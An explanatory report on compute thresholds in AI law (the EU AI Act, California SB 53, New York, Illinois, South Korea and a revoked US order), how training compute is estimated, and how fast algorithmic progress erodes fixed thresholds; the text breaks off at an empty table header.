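# Compute-based AI rules when capability stops tracking training compute: how they fail, how to test them and what to measure instead

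## Why rules count training compute

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation written into a law or regulation. If a developer uses more than that amount to train an AI model, the rule applies to the model or the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26.

Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as break into computer networks or help an amateur build a biological weapon. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and testing every existing model would be expensive. The amount of computation used in training is much easier to determine. It has also been a decent guide to ability, since for years the most capable language models were the ones trained with the most computation.

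Rules use compute in three ways. They can use it to trigger duties. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to evaluate the model, assess its risks and secure it against theft. Rules can also require companies to report compute, as the 2023 US executive order did for very large training runs and computing clusters. Finally, they can restrict compute, through export controls on chips or a cap on the size of training runs. All three uses assume that a model's ability tracks the compute used to train it.

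### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. People often confuse training compute with FLOP/s, the speed at which a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares total compute to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

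*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to perform 10^25 FLOP. Real runs take longer, because chips rarely work at their rated speed.

A language model uses compute at several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Inference is running the finished model, which uses compute every time someone asks it a question. The figures researchers quote for a model's training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run.

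For that run there is a handy shortcut, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive from the structure of the model. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4 more. That gives:

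**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the EU threshold.

The size of model that reaches the thresholds depends on how the developer splits compute between parameters and tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best split and concluded that the two should grow together, at around 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula gives compute equal to 120 times the square of the parameter count. A developer following this recipe reaches 10^25 FLOP with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and 10^26 with about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute therefore trains a model only about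 three times as large.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Best split near the EU line | 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Small model, long training (illustrative) | 100 billion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Best split just above 10^26 | 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 |

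Many developers now train models the way the illustrative row shows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they deliberately go far above 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. A FLOP count therefore doesn't measure a model's size, and a model with few parameters can still cross a threshold.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act let a developer estimate training compute either by tracking hardware use, as in the chip example, or by calculating it from the model's architecture, as with the factor of six.

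### From compute to loss, and from loss to danger

The reason anyone expects this count to say something about ability is a set of empirical regularities known as scaling laws. They concern the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Kaplan and McCandlish's team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with the budget well allocated, loss falls as a power of compute:

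**loss = (constant / compute)^0.05**

Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute, which is the gap between the EU and US thresholds, cuts the loss by only about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Yet small changes in loss go with large changes in what a model can do. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took around 70 times the compute of the model before. By the formula, each of those increases lowers the loss by about a fifth, and users noticed the difference.

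Hoffmann's group fitted a slightly different formula, which separates the sources of error:

**loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β**

E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra error from too little data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays about the same at every compute budget because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. Different experimental setups give different slopes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the power law as a local empirical model.

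A regulator then has to get from loss to risk, which takes two more steps. Loss correlates with capability, but unevenly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Capability correlates with risk, but risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler set out this whole chain and conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

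### Why defenders still prefer it

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that a crude proxy can still be the best one available when a regulator needs it. Training compute correlates with capability. It's also a single number that a developer can calculate easily, whereas dataset quality has no agreed unit and benchmarks go out of date.

An important advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, from the planned architecture and amount of data. They have good reason to do so carefully when the run costs millions of dollars. A rule can therefore require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Capability tests and user counts can't trigger requirements that early.

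Outsiders can also check the number. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, assuming optimistic prices, compared with $7 million for 10^25. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small companies.

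Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, while a developer who wants a model to look harmless could lower its benchmark score and keep most of its ability. This argument assumes that the method stays fixed. They accept that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but they class this as natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction is fair when judging intent, but it makes little difference to a regulator, who misses the model either way.

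### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that nobody knows with any confidence how risk varies with compute, and that the relationship keeps changing, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and on a public leaderboard of open models, more and more large models score below the best one with under 13 billion parameters. Hooker attributes this to better data and training methods, and adds that extra computation at inference can change a model's risk without changing its training compute. She also objects that no policy includes an explanation of why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number.

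The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, not compute, and small models often take a lot of compute to train. By the factor-of-six formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice what GPT-3 took, though GPT-3 has 22 times as many parameters.

Still, methods do improve, as Hoffmann's own experiment shows. DeepMind's Chinchilla used the same compute budget as its predecessor Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60 percent, yet both models fall on the same side of any compute threshold.

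Defenders mostly don't dispute this. They reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler want to use compute to pick which models get a closer look, and capability tests to determine what a developer must then do about them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes the same two-stage system and argues that without some filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that are obviously harmless, and that startups would suffer most.

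This reply deals well with harmless models that the filter catches, because the second stage clears them and only some testing is wasted. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody runs the second-stage test, so nobody finds out that the filter failed. The reply therefore works only as long as dangerous models are above the compute threshold. Transformer's article made the same point, and based its case on the observation that frontier language models (the most capable in existence) had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. It also conceded that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, might weaken this pattern.

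A rule that restricts compute directly, such as an export control or a training cap, has no second stage of assessment to correct a badly chosen number, so the number itself has to be right. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports using compute to govern AI, but warns that progress in hardware and software will make many such measures less effective over time.

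Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and an index of several risk measures instead of compute alone.

### Three forms of decoupling

Decoupling means that the link between a model's counted training compute and its capability weakens or breaks. This can happen in three ways, and each makes a compute threshold fail differently.

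**Drift** means that the same capability takes less compute each year as data and algorithms improve. The threshold stays fixed, so the models just below it get steadily more capable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who led the 2020 scaling-law study with Jared Kaplan, gave evidence of this on December 4, 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms. The figure includes post-training, so uncounted reinforcement learning can't explain the result, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

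Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets push more models over a fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can catch too many models while missing important ones, which makes it hard to say whether legislators should raise or lower it.

**Omission** occurs when developers spend compute that the rule does not count. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Heim and Koessler reasonably recommended in 2024 that rules count only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. They also noted that post-training improvements could match the effect of 5 to 20 times more training compute. Developers have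 since shifted much more of their effort to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Transformer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss, the quantity in the scaling laws, does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

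*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that spending far more compute on each answer could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. This has limits, since an older model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute. A rule that counted inference compute would have to track how people use a model, which its developer can't know in advance.

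**Break** means that a method reaches a dangerous capability with very little compute. Heim and Koessler allow for this through a possible shift away from deep learning, though they expected any such shift to be gradual. More ordinary versions already exist. Fine-tuning someone else's finished model typically takes under 1 percent of its pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls between omission and break, because the stronger model took a lot of compute but the developer of the copy needs very little. A regulator can respond to drift by lowering the threshold and to omission by counting more of the compute, but neither works against a break, because a threshold low enough to catch the method would also catch thousands of ordinary models.

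## What each threshold counts and what it assumes

Whether drift, omission or a break defeats a rule depends on the rule's wording. Anyone judging a threshold should start with the legal text and note which operations count, when the duties begin, which companies must comply, and what must be true of AI development for the threshold to cover the right models. Legislators rarely state that last assumption, so readers have to infer it from the rest.

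As of December 5, 2026, the EU, California and South Korea have compute thresholds in force. New York and Illinois have passed laws with thresholds that take effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government had a threshold from October 2023 until January 2025.

### The EU: a presumption that the Commission can correct

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the classification rule as it stood on July 27, 2026. A model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

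EU law uses capability as the legal test and compute as evidence of it, which lets the Commission correct the compute threshold in either direction.

When a model is above the threshold, its provider (the company that puts it on the EU market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The provider can attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that those arguments must be based on the model's capabilities. If they don't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

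A model below the threshold can still be included if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Annex XIII of the Act sets out seven criteria for designation. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, training compute (or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy), and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The other three, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are benchmarks and other evaluations, including of the model's autonomy and the tools it can use; its reach in the EU market; and its number of registered end-users. The Commission presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

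Parameters, data and compute all describe what went into training, so those criteria would tend to miss the same efficient models that fall below 10^25. Designation is a real fallback because it also considers evaluations and user numbers, which don't depend on training compute.

The fallback comes late, though. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains the two-week deadline by noting that companies allocate compute well before training, so they can see the threshold coming. The two weeks therefore start as soon as a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, whereas evaluations need a model that already exists. A provider whose model is below 10^25 also has no numerical test for when the model matches the most advanced ones. Unless the provider volunteers the information, the Commission or its panel has to identify the model unaided.

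### What goes into the EU count

The EU count is cumulative, so it includes more than the final pretraining run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* quotes the Act's explanation that the total includes all methods meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training, and producing it can add substantially to the total. If a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens and uses every parameter for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

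The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a separate, much lower figure of 10^23 FLOP to help determine whether a model is general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission treats the figure as an indication and allows exceptions both ways. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the category because it does one narrow job. An unusually versatile model can be inside it even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge adds that smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose.

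The Commission could change this figure quickly because no statute fixes it. The working paper it put out for consultation in April 2025 proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By July the Commission had raised the figure to 10^23, because the models in its examples that fell below that level were research projects by academics and nonprofits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. But the guidelines that set the figure don't bind providers. They describe how the Commission will enforce the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

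Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Fine-tuning usually takes under 1 percent of a model's pretraining compute, so this criterion exempts nearly everyone who modifies a model, including people who fine-tune one to remove its safeguards.

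Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds as needed to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of changes that might make an amendment necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In July 2026, two years after the Act became law, the compute threshold was still 10^25.

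The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the Act that month but not this one. The Commission's online edition flags the passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and none are in Article 51 or Article 52. Enforcement did change, however. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

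### California: a fixed line with a revenue test

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53* (2025).

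The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It continues after release, so repeated rounds of reinforcement learning can push a model that is already in public use over the threshold. The count for a new model built on an old one includes the old one's total, while the count for a model trained from scratch starts at zero.

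SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating training text, the total under the EU method is 1.1 × 10^26. Under SB 53 it is 9 × 10^25, below the threshold, unless generating the text counts as part of the training run. The developer is the first to decide whether it does, and nobody else is likely to review that decision.

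SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. Because intended use counts, duties can begin when the training run does. The definition leaves out a company that downloads a finished model trained with 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with little compute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly the EU's one-third rule in absolute numbers. SB 53 has no similar rule.

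The law divides frontier developers by revenue. All frontier developers have to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, are large frontier developers. They also have to publish a frontier AI framework, a written account of how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and only they face the law's civil penalties. The revenue test can only exempt frontier developers from the heavier duties, so a company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 has no duties under SB 53.

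Unlike the European Commission, California officials cannot designate a model that falls below the threshold, and a developer cannot obtain an exemption for a model above it. The duties also apply to individual models, so a company that once trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations owes no transparency report for a more capable successor trained from scratch with 8 × 10^25. This gap matters now that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26. The law encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving models below the threshold.

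SB 53's whistleblower section protects safety staff at a frontier developer who report catastrophic dangers from any foundation model, whatever its compute. An employee could therefore legally warn the state attorney general about a model that the rest of the law doesn't cover. This works only if the company has another model above the compute threshold and someone comes forward.

Developers also don't have to disclose their compute totals. The transparency report covers items such as the release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses, and for large developers it includes a summary of risk assessments. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the report how close a model is to the threshold, and a company that judges itself to be below it files nothing.

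By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Changing the compute threshold itself takes a new act of the Legislature. In making its recommendation, the department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, but a capability test does badly on the first because it needs a trained model. Following these criteria could therefore lead the department to keep a compute-based measure even though the evidence has weakened the case for it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats which companies the policy should cover as one of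 the design choices California still has to make.

### New York and Illinois: the same number, with different extras

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including the 10^26 line, the list of later training that counts toward it, and the $500 million revenue test. New York's version, the amended text of its RAISE Act, is in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's is in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws differ mainly in enforcement and timing.

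| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |
| First official report that can recommend changes | By January 1, 2027 | 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
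| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

New York's first definition, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was more ambitious. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a frontier model had to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. That version also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The distillation clause addressed one of the most obvious ways around a compute threshold, and neither California nor Illinois has a similar clause.

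The cost condition was a mistake, however. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for renting the chips for a 10^26 run was $70 million, so a developer with cheap enough hardware could have crossed the compute threshold without the law applying. Falling chip prices would have made this easier every year.

The governor signed the bill in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text has neither the cost condition nor the distillation clause, which was New York's only protection against distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, which brought the law closer to California's. The changes gave companies a simpler set of duties across states.

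The amended act does create a regulator with some discretion, an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider extra reporting requirements. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with this office containing whatever information it requires, so it could ask for training compute. But the act gives the office no express power to change the 10^26 figure, and the filing requirement doesn't reach companies that consider themselves below that figure.

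Illinois's yearly independent audit has the same problem. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit as the step that goes beyond the other two states. The auditor checks whether a large frontier developer has complied with the framework and transparency requirements, and might notice a model that the company had miscounted. But a company that has wrongly placed all its models below the threshold never hires an auditor. The Illinois definition of a frontier developer also lacks California's phrase about compute a company "intends to use", which makes it less clear when the duties begin during a training run.

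Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers deploy the same models everywhere. If so, a badly placed threshold in California's statute now affects the whole country, and fixing it takes three legislatures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a fair defense of the duties, because each company writes its own framework and can revise it. It doesn't extend to the test that decides which developers are covered, because that test is a fixed rule and can go out of date.

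### The federal order, and what came after it

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The drafters recognized that a specialized model might be dangerous at a scale where a general chatbot wouldn't be. Both figures were interim, and the Secretary of Commerce could replace them without going to Congress. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

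The EU and the three states have no separate threshold for biology. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the input types for the Commission to consider, but it applies only to general-purpose models, and a model that handles only protein sequences would rarely qualify. The state definitions require broad training data and general output, so they exclude such a model at any amount of compute.

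The federal scheme that followed is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a Trump administration order on "frontier models" sets no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. An official with access to classified testing could in principle pick models by what they can do, but a developer planning a training run has no published number to consult.

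A separate order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The state thresholds remain law for now, though SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, applies safety duties to AI systems above a level of cumulative training compute. A presidential decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP, so the government can change it without a new vote in the National Assembly.

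### Five assumptions behind the numbers

All these rules assume that most of a model's capability comes from its own training, in what amounts to one long run. They add up the operations behind a single model but leave out the developer's experiments, the compute the model uses when it answers, and most of what it gains from tools. The EU's rules depend least on this assumption because their designation criteria can take tools and autonomy into account.

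They also assume that *more compute means more capability*, at least reliably enough that the models above the line are more dangerous than those below it. Because this can fail, rules need a way to exempt weak models above the line and a way to cover strong models below it. The EU's rules include both.

A fixed number also assumes that *the compute needed for a given capability stays roughly stable between revisions*, so it matters who can change the number and how long that takes. California's advisory report is yearly, but the bill that would have to follow could take another year or more. The Commission can act without new legislation, but that power helps little until the Commission uses it.

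Next, *the developer has to know its total and report it*. Knowing it is hard for a company that builds on someone else's model, so the EU guidelines provide a substitute figure. A provider in the EU has to send the Commission the information that shows its model meets the condition. The state laws rely on each company to classify itself.

Finally, a threshold keeps regulation manageable only if *few actors can reach it*. Crowell & Moring count a handful of models above 10^26 today and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A revenue test eases the burden on small companies regardless of risk, so a small company with a very dangerous model also gets lighter treatment.

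The table shows which rules have a fallback when an assumption fails. A fallback is a procedure that can change the threshold, or correct the outcome for a particular model or company, without new legislation.

| Assumption | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capability comes from one training run | **Yes**: designation can rest on tests, autonomy and tools | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** |
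| More compute means more capability | **Yes**: designation below the line, rebuttal above it | **Partly**: staff can report dangers from smaller models | **No** | **No** | **Partly**: separate 10^23 line for biology |
| The compute needed is stable between revisions | **Yes**: Commission can amend the figure | **No**: yearly advice to the Legislature | **No**: yearly advice from 2028 | **No**: yearly advice from 2029 | **Yes**: Commerce Secretary could replace the figure |
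| The developer knows and reports the total | **Yes**: Commission can designate a model without a notification | **No**: no duty to report compute | **Partly**: regulator can demand it from covered companies | **Partly**: filings and audits, for covered companies only | **No**: relied on company reports |
| Few actors can reach the threshold | **Partly**: providers can contest one model at a time, and the Commission can raise the line | **Partly**: revenue test lightens duties | **Partly**: revenue test lightens duties | **Partly**: revenue test lightens duties | **Partly**: Commerce Secretary could raise the line |

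## Estimating how fast a threshold goes out of date

New York, Illinois and California have each fixed a number that only a legislature can change. How much that matters depends on how quickly the compute behind a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

**equivalent compute = threshold ÷ g^t**

Equivalent compute is the amount needed t years later to reach a capability that originally required the threshold amount. If it falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, the equivalent compute for a 10^26 threshold is 27 times smaller after three years. If g = 60, it is 216,000 times smaller. Published estimates of g cover this whole range, partly because the data are poor and partly because the estimates describe different developers.

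### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

This yearly fall is usually called algorithmic progress, although better training data probably accounts for much of it. To estimate it, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and score on some measure of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, explains that this data is hard to get because companies often keep their training compute secret and most benchmarks become too easy for models before anyone can trace a long trend.

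Researchers have two ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Some pick a fixed level of capability and plot the compute used by the models that reached it over time. This needs few assumptions, but often only a handful of models are at any one level. Others fit an equation linking compute, capability and time across all the models, and calculate the yearly rate from it. This uses more of the data, but the rate will be wrong if the equation is wrong.

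### Threefold a year: the historical estimate

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and other researchers, who used both methods. They worked from each model's parameter count and training data and looked only at pretraining. The 95 percent confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

The equation in that study assumes that algorithmic quality depends only on the date, but some labs have better methods than others at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill and two colleagues later made their own estimate, which was also threefold, with an interval of 2 to 40.

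A simple comparison gives a similar answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Epoch AI calculates that this is a gain of two to five times a year.

The threefold rate is an average for the whole field and is a poor guide to the period since developers moved their effort into reinforcement learning. It is still reasonable for judging how a threshold written in 2023 looked to the people who wrote it.

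### Sixfold a year: the frontier estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem of short-lived benchmarks by combining 38 of them into one capability scale. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

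Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The two are hard to separate because labs improved their methods and raised their budgets at the same time. So the researchers estimated k from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families had enough public data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168.

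With k fixed at 0.168, we can calculate each model's b from its compute and capability score. Among models that set a new capability record, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm of the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, a year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute itself falls about sixfold a year.

Almost all the uncertainty is about k, which measures how much compute contributes to capability. If k is low, better methods must explain more of the gains, so the estimated rate of progress in methods is higher. LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold rate and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold rate. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Estimates across the three families range from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold, so I would treat the sixfold estimate as rough.

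 The paper's other ways of calculating the rate gave tenfold and twentyfold.

Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they set a capability record. These models come from the developers who get the most capability out of each operation. The compute these developers needed to reach a given capability fell about ninefold a year, with estimates from threefold to fortyfold. This group matters at least as much as the record-setters when setting a threshold, because its models are the most likely to be strong and still below the threshold.

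### How cheaply followers catch up

Aaron Scher used the fixed-level method in 2025, and his median estimate was 16-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's review. His overall best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

This method mostly describes models behind the frontier, because each point on the line after the first is a model that matched an earlier frontier model's capability with less training compute.

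Estimates based on only a few models can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a trend, that is a fivefold gain every month, or 5^12 (about 240 million) a year. The gap mostly reflects a difference in efficiency between two labs at about the same time.

Distillation also speeds up followers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so any dataset that includes distilled models will overstate how much methods improved. The copy's capabilities still matter to a regulator, however little compute its own training took. But distillation can't take a follower past the model it copies, so a follower rate describes how fast existing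 capabilities spread and can't predict when a new one will appear.

The sixtyfold figure comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The paper gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year, citing Ho and Scher. Sixtyfold is well above Scher's best guess but well inside his interval, so it works as a cautious upper figure for planning.

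| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study by Ho and others | Both | 3× | 1.5–64× | The field as a whole, pretraining only |
| Ho and colleagues, record-setting models | Fitted equation | 6× | 1–50× | The frontier |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Fitted equation | 9× | 3–40× | The most efficient developers |
| Scher | Fixed level | 20× | 2–200× | Mostly followers |
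| Ho's personal best guess, early 2026 | Judgment | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including post-training |

Ho's own guess is higher than the sixfold estimate partly because it is meant to include post-training, which the published studies mostly miss. Developers disclose too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend. Only piecemeal estimates exist, such as one that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute.

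### What the rates do to 10^26

The table applies the formula to the threshold in the three state laws. The last column uses Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million to rent the chips for a 10^26 run, and does not adjust for any fall in chip prices since then.

| Yearly rate | Compute needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold | Chip rental for the 3-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
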